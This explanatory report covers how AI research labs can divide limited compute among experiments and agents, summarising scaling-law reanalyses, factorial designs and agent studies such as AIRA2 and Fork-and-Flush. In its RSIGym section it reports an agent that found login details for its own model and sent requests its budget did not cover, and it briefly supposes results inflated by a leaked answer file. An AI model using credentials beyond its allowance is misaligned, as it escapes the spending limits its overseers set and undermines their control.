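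### When a false lead is cheap

There is a reasonable case against spending much on these remedies, because a false lead does little harm if a later stage catches it or if the useless change has almost no effect. Sun and colleagues compared methods for deciding which changes to adopt, using agents that improved a classification program over 200 rounds, with 2,000 examples to judge each change. When the agents simply adopted the best-looking change, nearly 20 percent of adoptions were false, yet the final program was 7.04 points better than the original. The researchers' own method made no false adoptions and gained 7.02 points. The Bonferroni correction also made none, but it rejected so many real improvements that it gained only 2.35 points, though it gained 6.90 with 10,000 examples.

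Hu and Tang likewise found that stricter acceptance rules did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. One rule used half the questions to choose a winner and the other half to confirm it, which left fewer questions for each decision.

A lucky result is more useful when the laboratory wants a finished product than when it wants to learn about a method. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that taking the best valid program from three attempts reliably gave a better program, even though three attempts couldn't show which agent was better. They could measure each program accurately on many flights, so a lucky program stayed good. But when a laboratory tests a training method on a small model, it discards that model, and a lucky seed won't help the large one.

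The case for tolerating false leads weakens as the final check takes more compute. Suppose that every idea must pass a near-frontier run that uses as much compute as 1,000 small tests and has 80 percent power. The laboratory starts with 1,000 ideas and can screen them in three ways.

| Screening before the near-frontier run | Near-frontier runs needed | Working ideas confirmed | Total compute per confirmed idea |
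|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests (1 unit each) | about 58 | 8 | about 7,300 units |
| Larger tests (10 units each) | about 88 | 32 | about 3,000 units |
| Small tests, then larger tests of the ideas that pass | about 10 | 6.4 | about 1,900 units |

Screening with small tests alone uses the most compute of the options here, because nearly five out of six near-frontier runs go to useless ideas. It saves compute only if the final check uses less than about 42 small tests would. Adding an intermediate stage prevents most of this waste, but it also rejects more working ideas.

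These figures assume that errors at one stage are independent of errors at the next. An optimizer whose advantage disappears at larger sizes could pass every small test and fail only in the near-frontier run. A result that depends on a leaked answer file could pass even that run. The laboratory would then build on the result, and every agent that used the new version as its baseline would inherit the fault. A code review by another agent, preferably one based on a different model, is therefore worth doing before a near-frontier run. It requires inference but no further experiments.

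## Research that needs little new compute

When no chips are free for experiments, researchers can review code, reanalyse old runs, prepare later experiments and find ways to reduce the compute those experiments need. Agents need some chips for their own inference, but most of this work takes far fewer GPU-hours than training a model.

### Reanalysing existing models

A scaling law usually requires training a series of models of different sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other organisations had already published. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model captured about 97 percent of the variation. One of these, roughly a model's general ability, captured nearly 80 percent by itself. To predict a model's error rate on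 another task, they fitted

error = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1. The researchers estimate h, α and the three weights β from the data.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and checked it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, and how much larger models benefit from being asked to reason step by step. The researchers also published predictions in May 2024 and found that these held up on models released over the next few months. Evaluating 12 well-chosen models was enough to reproduce the main trends for prompting methods. By comparison, training just one of the 47 weaker models, Llama 2 7B, would take about 94,000 GPU-hours by the earlier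 rules of thumb.

The method can't isolate the effect of a single change, because published models differ in many ways. Ruan and colleagues accept that choosing pretraining settings still requires new runs.

Researchers can also reuse old training logs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) gathered 1.9 million logged training steps from 485 published models, including the Pythia and OLMo families. Scaling laws fitted to losses from throughout each run predicted the losses of large models much better than laws fitted only to losses from the end of training. Ignoring the first 10 billion tokens, when losses are erratic, reduced the error for some families from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

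Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent, using checkpoints from one-billion-parameter models and some constants from other work. With the same approach, their error was 37 percent when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion to 175 billion parameters in the OPT family.

A close fit to old data can also be misleading. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's answer. When extrapolated, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of the difference arose because the standard method hadn't found the best fit, which a better algorithm can correct. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1 percent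 of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. More analysis can measure that ambiguity, but resolving it takes new data, probably from a larger run.

Agents can already do this kind of analysis. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems the results of completed runs and asked them to find laws that would predict the results of larger ones. Each agent had one hour on two ordinary processors, plus inference from its underlying model. The runs from just two of the 14 data sources had taken about 120,000 GPU-hours of compute. On 30 deliberately difficult tasks, each system's median law explained 72 to 75 percent of the variation in the results withheld from the agents, compared with 46 percent for a standard power law.

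### Sharing training runs

Researchers can use published checkpoints to study new questions without training the models themselves. The *DataDecide* project took about 820,000 GPU-hours. It would take about two GPU-hours to score all 75 of its one-billion-parameter models on a new test of ten million tokens.

Researchers who reuse old models need to know how they were made. Choshen and colleagues point out that two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, from before and after its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, differ in loss by 40 percent. Someone who compared the older version with a model trained on different data could easily mistake the effect of the code for an effect of the data.

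A new training run can also serve several experiments at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments altered 1.8 percent of the data. In one, they inserted texts about fictional entities and adjusted how often these appeared until the model learned the facts. In another, they replaced 0.09 percent of the data with maths problems. By the earlier rules of thumb, the run took about 2,100 GPU-hours, and ten separate runs would have taken about 21,000.

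Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings. Bordt and Pawelczyk also continued training from existing checkpoints to test whether the experiments affected one another, and found negligible interactions. This is good evidence that researchers can test small, unrelated changes to the data in the same training run. The approach wouldn't work for comparing optimizers or architectures, because changing either one affects the whole model.

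For larger changes, researchers can use a factorial design, training models with different combinations of changes. To test changes A, B and C, for example, a laboratory trains one model for each of the eight combinations and measures the gain in training efficiency over the unchanged model.

| Changes included | Gain if effects add up | Gain if B and C conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
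| A | 2% | 2% |
| B | 1% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 0% |
| A and B | 3% | 3% |
| A and C | 2% | 2% |
| B and C | 1% | −1% |
| A, B and C | 3% | 1% |

The estimated effect of A is the average of the four runs with A minus the average of the four without it. If the effects are additive, that is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 points. Every run contributes to all three estimates. Testing one change at a time with the same precision would take four runs of the unchanged model and four of each change, or 16 in total. For billion-parameter models, the factorial design takes about 1,080 GPU-hours instead of 2,160.

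The laboratory could halve this again by training only the four models with an odd number of changes, but it would then have to assume that no two changes interact. If B and C do conflict, the estimated effect of A from those four runs is

(2 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1

so A looks half as good as it is because of a conflict between two other changes. With all eight runs, the estimate for A is still correct and the laboratory can see the conflict.

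A standard design can estimate the average effects of fifty changes in 52 runs, but only if the changes don't interact. That assumption becomes more tempting as the number of changes grows, even though the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapped heavily. Each run would also include about half of the changes, so one change that made training collapse would ruin about half the runs.

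### Preventing wasted runs

Agents without chips can check experiments that are still waiting in the queue. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, and all of them described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said debugging took about 70 percent of coding time. Another described starting on a single machine with a model known to work, then adding one complication at a time until the fault appeared.

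If bugs spoiled one in ten experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each, and a trial run of 10 GPU-hours revealed half of these bugs, the trial would save an average of 50 GPU-hours per experiment, five times what it uses. Bugs that don't crash a run waste the most compute, since the run continues to the end and produces a plausible but wrong result.

Researchers can also write the analysis before the results arrive. One of Owen's interviewees designed experiments to have two distinct outcomes, each supporting a different hypothesis. If a researcher can't say which decision each outcome would change, the laboratory can cancel the experiment before it uses any compute.

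An agent can watch a run continuously, which one interviewee called "babysitting". Choshen and colleagues found that researchers can generally estimate a run's final loss about a third of the way through training. If half of all runs are clearly not worth finishing at that point, stopping them saves a third of the total compute, but some of them might have caught up later.

### Making experiments cheaper

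Faster code lets the same compute budget cover more experiments. If engineers cut the chip time of every experiment by 20 percent, one that took 1,000 GPU-hours takes 800. The example budget of 10,000 GPU-hours a week then covers 12.5 such experiments instead of ten, or 25 percent more. Raising utilisation from 25 to about 31 percent would have the same effect.

Testing the faster code uses some compute, but the laboratory recovers it quickly. If the work takes 500 GPU-hours and the faster code saves 2,000 a week, the laboratory recovers the compute in less than two days. Agents are well suited to the work because each test can be short and has a clear measure of success.

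The scientific benefit may be proportionally smaller than the compute saving. In the one-round model, where the laboratory tests many ideas and adopts only the best, increasing the budget from 1,000 to 1,250 GPU-hours raises the expected gain by about 6 percent. If the laboratory can adopt every promising idea and has plenty more to test, the gain can rise by 25 percent, in proportion to the budget.

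Better utilisation also has a hard limit. A laboratory that starts at 25 percent utilisation can at most quadruple its effective budget, and in practice it would gain less. Better algorithms don't have that limit, because they reduce the number of operations an experiment needs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. The arithmetic is correct, but the efficiency gain helps less if researchers need near-frontier runs and the largest training runs also use the better algorithms.

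### Reading, theory and prompts

Seven of Owen's eight interviewees mentioned studying other people's work, usually in a literature review at the start of a project. One did this to check that an idea was new. If a review shows that ten planned experiments, each needing 100 GPU-hours, already have reliable answers, the laboratory can skip them and save 1,000 GPU-hours.

Theory can also replace runs, as the μP rules do when they spare a laboratory a full-size search for the learning rate.

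Work on prompts and tools requires no training, but its compute needs vary widely. Testing a new prompt on 600 questions with an eight-billion-parameter model takes one chip a few minutes if the answers are about 1,000 tokens long. Testing a new tool for agents that work for days takes far more compute. One full test of the AIRA2 system, for example, uses eight GPUs for 72 hours on each of 30 competitions, which comes to more than 17,000 GPU-hours.

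### What researchers expect

No public experiment has measured how much all this work could speed up a laboratory whose chips are fully occupied, so the available estimates are opinions. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five researchers about a company with 900 times as much cognitive labour. They thought that AI labour could probably get significantly more insight from limited compute, and that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

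Their individual answers varied widely. The overall figures below are the years that some amount of progress would normally take, divided by the years it would take in the scenario. The other columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | If no experiment had bugs | With better-designed experiments | With smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
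| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bug. One researcher counted experiments that run correctly but address a misguided question, and thought avoiding these would bring a significant gain. Others expected little gain from better experimental design. One of them argued that many people are already good at choosing experiments, that noise limits how good anyone can get, and that past experiments offer limited guidance about what to try next. If that is right, reanalysing a laboratory's own logs has less value than the scaling-law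 studies suggest.

The range of 2 to 20 doesn't apply directly to a fixed budget, because the interviewers told the researchers to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewers also recruited all five through their own contacts and thought the group best represented people who expect fairly rapid progress. The estimates do suggest strongly diminishing returns, since even the most optimistic researcher expected a 900-fold increase in labour to speed up progress only 20-fold.

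Owen's interviews, published in August 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Two of the eight researchers expected agents to run experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, while the others expected mostly better assistants. Less than two years later, agents in systems such as AIRA2 were running experiments on their own. Three of the eight were also concerned that a lack of compute could hold back automation even when agents were capable enough, and suggested that laboratories might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models.

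### How far the work can stretch

Inference compute is one limit on this kind of research. In the earlier example, a thousand agents used 8,400 of the laboratory's 10,000 weekly GPU-hours on inference alone. If they all spent the week reanalysing logs, the laboratory would have only 1,600 GPU-hours left to test what they found.

Old data also covers only what earlier researchers chose to measure. Meng and colleagues tested how much the choice of runs matters by hiding the results and making the agents buy them, usually at prices based on training compute. The agents' median scores fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.24–0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The share of attempts that failed or did no better than predicting the average rose from 11 to 32 percent. Agents that bought every result did about as well as before, so the drop came from the choice of runs.

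The agents tended to buy cheap experiments, which often left out conditions they needed for extrapolation. In one task, they had to predict the performance of image models from 22 groups, each with its own design and training method. Two cheap results per group weren't enough to tell how fast that group improved with more data. Full results for a few groups were enough only if the others improved at the same rate. A laboratory's archive may have similar gaps, because researchers ran its experiments to answer other questions. A few well-chosen new runs may fill those gaps with little compute. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best median score when agents had to buy results, typically spent only 4 percent of the price of the full set.

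Testing many hypotheses on one archive also produces false discoveries, and repeating the analysis on the same data won't expose them. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their predictions on models that didn't exist when they made the predictions. A laboratory can do the same with its next batch of experiments, but it has to wait for the results.

Nobody has measured how quickly the easy reanalyses would run out. New experiments add data to reanalyze, but only as fast as the available chips allow. Forethought's self-described rough note on compute bottlenecks argues that AI research has many possible ways around compute-heavy experiments and that only one has to work. That is a reason not to assume that progress would stop when chips run short, but it isn't evidence that any particular approach would keep working.

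## Fixed budgets split among AI agents: measured results

Several research groups have given AI agents a fixed budget and measured whether one long search or several shorter ones finds the better solution. Different groups count the budget in GPU-hours, model tokens, experiments, or hours of agent time, and a result in one unit can't be converted into another.

### AIRA2 with one, four and eight agents

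The clearest GPU-hour measurements come from AIRA2, the Meta system that attempts past Kaggle competitions. Each agent has its own Nvidia H200 GPU, and all the agents share a database of earlier solutions and their scores. Whenever an agent becomes free, AIRA2 gives it an earlier solution to improve or, 15 percent of the time, two to combine, without waiting for the other agents to finish. The agent studies the data, runs small trials, fixes bugs and submits a new solution, which AIRA2 scores and adds to the database.

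The program strongly favours solutions that scored well. It ranks solutions by score and picks each with a probability proportional to the fifth power of its position counted from the bottom. If the database holds ten solutions, the best has a 45 percent chance of being picked next, the second 27 percent and the third 15 percent.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with one, two, four and eight agents on 30 competitions, for up to 72 hours each. These are the average percentile ranks they list:

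| Agents, with one GPU each | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Within each column, eight agents used eight times as many GPU-hours as one, so the columns don't compare equal budgets. With 24 GPU-hours each, eight agents running for three hours scored 3.1 points higher than one agent running for 24 hours. A laboratory with eight chips and eight such problems would therefore do slightly better to use all eight chips on one problem at a time, for three hours per problem, than to give each problem one chip for 24 hours.

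The GPU-hours cover only the experiments, not inference for the agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 model. Both set-ups total 24 hours of agent work, so they probably used similar amounts of inference.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the advantage of eight agents grows to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 points at 144. These two figures are less reliable because the runs lasted only 72 hours, and a single agent would have needed 96 or 144. They don't explain how they made the comparison, but the gaps look as if the single agent's score was held at its 72-hour level of 63.5. Averaging the results for each competition gives 68.8 for eight agents after 12 hours, which is 5.3 points above that level. A single agent would probably have kept improving. Under the law they fitted to their data, its score would have been about 64 at 96 hours and 66 at 144, which cuts the gaps to roughly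 4.6 and 5.2 points.

Four agents scored at least as high as eight. With 96 GPU-hours, four agents scored 71.2 and eight scored 68.8. Four agents reached 76.5 with 288 GPU-hours, while eight reached 76.0 with 576. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, though much of that comes from differences between competitions, and every set-up was tested on the same ones. Several agents clearly did better than one, but these results aren't enough to tell whether eight are better than four.

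The parallel agents' advantage over a single agent is surprising, because the parallelization penalty means the single agent should have needed no more compute than the group. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the single agent gets trapped refining one kind of solution, while several agents working from the same parent produce different descendants before anyone knows which is best. But one agent could do the same by developing several solutions in turn. The measured advantage is therefore probably evidence that the single agent searched too narrowly, and a better search rule might remove it.

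### The fitted law

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted all the Gemini 3.0 results with

score = 100g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here N is the number of agents, t is the number of hours each works, and the constants are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. These constants match the measured scores only if the logarithms are base 10. For eight agents over 72 hours, base 10 gives a score of 78, close to the measured 76.0, whereas natural logarithms give 95.

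With a budget of B GPU-hours and one GPU per agent, each agent works for t = B/N hours. The score rises with g, so the best number of agents is the one that maximises

log(γB/N + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Let x = βN and y = γB/N. Adding agents raises x and lowers y, but their product is always βγB. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + x)/x × ln(1 + x) = (1 + y)/y × ln(1 + y)

The function on each side always increases, so the two sides are equal only when x = y. Then βN = γB/N, and

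N = √(γB/β)

With the published constants, N is about 0.74√B. Quadrupling the budget doubles both the best number of agents and the time each one works. For 192 GPU-hours, the law predicts:

| Agents | Hours each | Predicted score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 67 | Extrapolation beyond 72 hours |
| 4 | 48 | 73 | Within the measured range |
| 8 | 24 | 74 | Within the measured range (measured score 71.8) |
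| 10 | 19.2 | 74 | Extrapolation beyond eight agents |
| 50 | 3.8 | 71 | Extrapolation beyond eight agents |
| 100 | 1.9 | 67 | Extrapolation beyond eight agents |

Using anywhere from four to twenty agents gives a result within about a point of the best. A hundred agents do no better than one, because each has too little time.

The predictions above eight agents depend heavily on the formula, which the researchers chose partly for its behaviour at the extremes. The formula always gives a higher score for more agents if the time per agent stays the same, so it can't describe a group that gets worse as it grows. It already overstates the benefit of going from four agents to eight. At 72 hours it predicts a rise of 3.6 points, but the measured score fell by 0.5. It also has no term for the length of an experiment. AIRA2 lets a single program run for up to nine hours, which would be impossible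 if each of a hundred agents had only 1.9 hours.

A different model can change the best split. For Gemini 3.1, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β the same, fitted the other two constants to runs with one and two agents, and predicted the scores of eight agents with a typical error of 3.6 points. With those constants, the best number of agents for 192 GPU-hours is four instead of ten. But the estimate of four is rough, because the same constants give a score of 62 for eight agents after three hours, and the measured score was 71.7.

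### Agents that share nothing

The gains in AIRA2 mostly disappeared when the agents couldn't build on earlier solutions. In a control experiment, eight agents on eight GPUs wrote every solution from scratch, and the researchers kept the best one. After 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours, they scored 65.2, compared with 76.0 for eight agents with the shared database. A single agent with its own database scored 63.5 with an eighth of the compute.

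The control agents improved from 54.7 after three hours to 64.0 after 24, then gained only 1.2 points over the next two days. By then, they had made so many attempts that another fresh one was unlikely to beat their best.

The 10.8-point gap overstates the value of sharing between agents, because each control agent also forgot its own previous attempt whenever it submitted a solution. A cleaner control would be eight separate searches, each with a private database. Its score would presumably fall between the other two.

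### Periodic forking at equal token budgets

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with several ways of dividing it. Each run had a budget of $60 to $1,000 in model tokens, counted as credits worth about a cent each. The 13 tasks included packing shapes into a rectangle, scheduling jobs on machines and breaking a cipher.

Cai and colleagues first ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The runs stalled at scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and the differences lasted even after much more spending. A language model judged which solutions used similar methods, and by its judgments most runs stayed close to their initial approach, in regions the researchers call "idea basins".

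The method starts with four agents working separately. After each has used about 6 percent of the budget, the best one continues alone. When a third of the budget has been used, the program makes four copies of that agent's files and gives each to an agent with an empty chat history. It again keeps only the best of the four, and does the same at two-thirds. Successive halving also drops weaker candidates, but it doesn't start a new group from the winner's work.

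| | One long run | Best of four runs | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget behind the final solution | 100% | 25% | about 46% |
| Average score over 13 tasks | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Score on the image-classifier task | 0.429 | 0.560 | 0.572 |

The averages use a scale on which each task's worst run scores 0 and its best scores 1, which makes small differences look large. Fork-and-flush raised the average raw score only from 72.59 to 72.81 on one facility-planning task, but from 24.6 to 49.5 on a task about ordering 1,000 elements. It had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was the cipher task, where one long run solved 155 of 200 cases and fork-and-flush solved about 145.

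On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. A single run scored 0.45. Clearing its chat history raised the score to 0.55, forking without clearing raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Part of the benefit therefore requires no additional agents. Explicitly telling branches to try a different approach made no measurable difference. Half of the later branches received this instruction, and they won 46 percent of the rounds.

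These results don't show how to divide GPU-hours, because the programs the agents wrote and ran used no credits. Those programs took up most of the running time, and some ran for up to two days. Four branches could run four such programs at once, so the forked runs may have used more hardware. Only the image-classifier task involves training a neural network, and on that task forking barely beat the best of four separate runs.

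### Many small teams

Agents can also work in teams and share their findings as they work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten, and a single team of 100. Every agent worked for 12 hours, so each arrangement had a budget of 1,200 agent-hours, but the researchers didn't equalise GPU-hours or tokens. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and team members could read and post on a shared forum. The researchers counted only the best solution.

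The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, with an average advantage of 27 percent. One team of ten beat ten separate agents by an average of 10 percent. The largest difference was on a task about formalising a mathematical proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the formula for the best of several normal draws. If one attempt has an average score of μ and a spread of σ, the best of n attempts is expected to score

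μ + σ × m

where m is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. On a machine-learning task about classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The best of 100 agents should then score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7, and the best of ten teams 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. That is a 13 percent advantage for the teams, and the measured one was 17 percent. The formula gets the direction right on nine of the 12 tasks. It does badly when many attempts fail outright or when the scores run into a ceiling.

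A single large team has only one attempt, so it can't benefit from luck. Average scores also fell when team size rose from 64 to 100 members, on all four tasks where the researchers tried teams that large. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8 to 30 percent. Members often copied a colleague's best solution within minutes, which spreads good ideas but can pull a large group towards one approach. The forum may be partly responsible for the lower scores, because its index listed only new and unread posts for the two largest team sizes. The researchers ran each large size only one to five times.

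Giving a single agent more time helped very little on the network task. Doubling its session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing a forum for 6 hours, which uses the same total agent time, raised the average by 5.4 points. Adding a manager made teams worse on a groundwater problem. When one agent assigned the work and the others could communicate only through it, the best of ten teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager.

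### Autoresearch and equal numbers of experiments

The autoresearch loop is named after a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In his version, the agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains the model for five minutes after each edit, so an edit that slows training helps only if its benefit outweighs the lost training steps.

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how Karpathy spent months tuning his training setup by hand, then left an agent to work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another. The figures usually quoted for autoresearch are about 700 experiments and an 11 percent gain. At five minutes each, 700 runs take about 58 hours one after another, too long for one night on one machine. The gain shows that many very short runs can improve a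 well-tuned program, but not whether dividing the same compute differently would have done better.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared this loop with five other search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each strategy got 100 experiments per attempt, and each experiment could take up to 40 minutes on one GPU. The budget fixed the number of experiments, but GPU-hours and tokens could differ between strategies.

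Autoresearch, which always builds on its current best version, improved on the starting programs by an average of 0.192 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the score. The AI Scientist v2, which keeps a branching tree of versions and returns to the most promising ones, averaged 0.193. An earlier version of the AI Scientist, which writes a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, was one of the two worst performers. As in the AIRA2 control experiment, its separate lines of work couldn't use one another's results.

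Zou and colleagues found that autoresearch did best where small edits often helped, while broader searches did better where improvements were rare. They then built an agent that follows one line of research until it stalls, then branches out, and it beat the other six. Cai and colleagues tried a similar rule, but in 15 of 25 early runs it never detected a stall because of tiny improvements and uneven spending, so they fork on a fixed schedule instead.

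### Doubling one agent's budget

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget directly, but set it in dollars. Each run has one agent, which tries to improve a small language model by training it and rewriting the software around it. The budget covers training, test runs of the model and the use of other models, while the agent's own inference is billed separately.

Raising the allowance from $500 to $1,000 gave higher scores in three of four comparisons, but two of the gains were below three percentage points. In the fourth comparison, the agent spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower. Each combination was run once, so these differences could easily be due to chance. None of these agents spent its full allowance. In the main experiment, one agent spent 6.5 percent of the money available over five runs, and the heaviest spender used 83 percent.

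A single agent may therefore leave part of a large budget unused, which is a practical reason to divide it. RSIGym doesn't test whether dividing a budget helps, since it never splits one among several agents. One of its runs does show that a budget has to be enforced. Claude Opus 5 found the login details for its own model and used them to send 15 requests that its allowance didn't cover. The requests cost only about six cents, but the researchers stopped the run and excluded it.

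### From Kaggle to a frontier laboratory

None of these studies divides a budget among near-frontier training runs. The largest budget in the AIRA2 experiments was 576 GPU-hours per competition, and Epoch AI's low estimate for training GPT-4.5 is about 150,000 times that.

The difference in size matters because splitting the budget in these studies hardly changed how large an experiment could be. In AIRA2, each experiment ran on one GPU whether the agent worked alone or with seven others, so the split changed how many experiments ran at once and how soon the agents could use the results. A laboratory that divides 10,000 GPU-hours among a thousand researchers also has to shrink each experiment, and the studies don't estimate the loss from doing so.

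The scores are also unusually trustworthy. A Kaggle solution gets its score on data much like the final test data, so the correlation ρ between that score and the final test score is close to one. For a training method tested on a small model, ρ is usually lower. Every method that keeps the best of several runs needs an automatic score. Wang and colleagues note that without one, picking the best team would become a separate problem, and Karpathy expects agents to do worse on work that is hard to measure.

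More searching may also help on Kaggle because many winning solutions are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search could simply raise the chance that the model recalls one, an advantage it wouldn't have in new research.

The benefit of splitting also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables and measured how much repeated runs differed. The runs differed most when a model achieved about half of what a specialised solver could, and hardly at all when the puzzle was trivial or hopeless. Keeping the best of several runs gains nothing if they all give the same result. Wang and colleagues saw part of this pattern with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as teams added little on tasks that were already easy for it. A split that works well for one project may therefore waste compute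 on another, and the best split for a project could change with the next model.

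## When another researcher adds almost nothing

In AIRA2, each new agent came with its own GPU, but a laboratory that adds researchers without adding chips soon has more ideas than it can test. After that, another researcher speeds up progress only by helping choose better experiments or by doing work that needs few chips.

### Choosing among surplus ideas

Suppose the chips can test b ideas a day and each of N researchers proposes one. If N is larger than b, the laboratory has to leave some ideas untested. As in the one-round model, the ideas' true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and spread τ. Someone predicts each idea's effect in advance, and the laboratory tests the b ideas with the best predictions. Let q, the correlation between predictions and true effects, stand for research taste. The average true effect of the tested ideas is then

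τ × q × s

where s is the average of the top b/N of a standard normal distribution. If the laboratory can test one idea in ten, s is 1.75. It rises to 2.67 for one in a hundred and 3.37 for one in a thousand. When q is zero, the tested ideas are no better than a random sample, however many the laboratory could choose from.

Suppose also that the tests are accurate and the laboratory adopts every idea with a positive effect. With 100 researchers and a budget of 100 tests, it tests every idea and gains 0.40τ per test on average. The table shows how much faster it progresses with more researchers and the same number of tests.

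| Researchers | Perfect foresight (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | No foresight (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and a q of 0.2 gains more from raising q to 0.5 than from hiring another 99,000 people with the same taste.

Even with perfect foresight, the thousandth researcher adds only 0.047τ a day on average. Their idea has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, and when it is, it displaces another that was nearly as good. Enough compute for one more test would add 1.28τ, or 27 times as much.

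Surplus researchers can also help as judges. If a single prediction has a q of 0.2 and the judges' errors are independent, the average of ten predictions has a q of 0.54. Copies of one model probably share many of their errors. If the correlation between any two of their predictions is 0.9, averaging ten of them raises q only to 0.21.

Predicting which ideas will work best is more valuable when effects have fat tails. With a tail coefficient of 2, ten times as many proposals would roughly triple the average effect of the ideas tested, if someone could pick out the best ones. Managers at Bing failed to do this when they gave the ad-headline idea a low priority.

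### Production functions and ceilings

Economists usually approach the problem with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Here the output is the pace of algorithmic progress and the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute K, both measured relative to today. The most common choice in this debate is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

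pace = [wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w reflects how much compute matters at the starting point. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and is unrelated to the correlation ρ used for small training runs. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other. In that case, as labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ).

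Forethought illustrates this with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2. For ten times the labour, L^ρ is 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace of 2.8. The same calculation for other values gives:

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
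| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Equal weights mean that 1 percent more labour and 1 percent more compute would each raise today's pace by half a percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in pace from 1 percent more of that input. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If research spending divides the same way, w is two-thirds, and with a ρ of −0.2 the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

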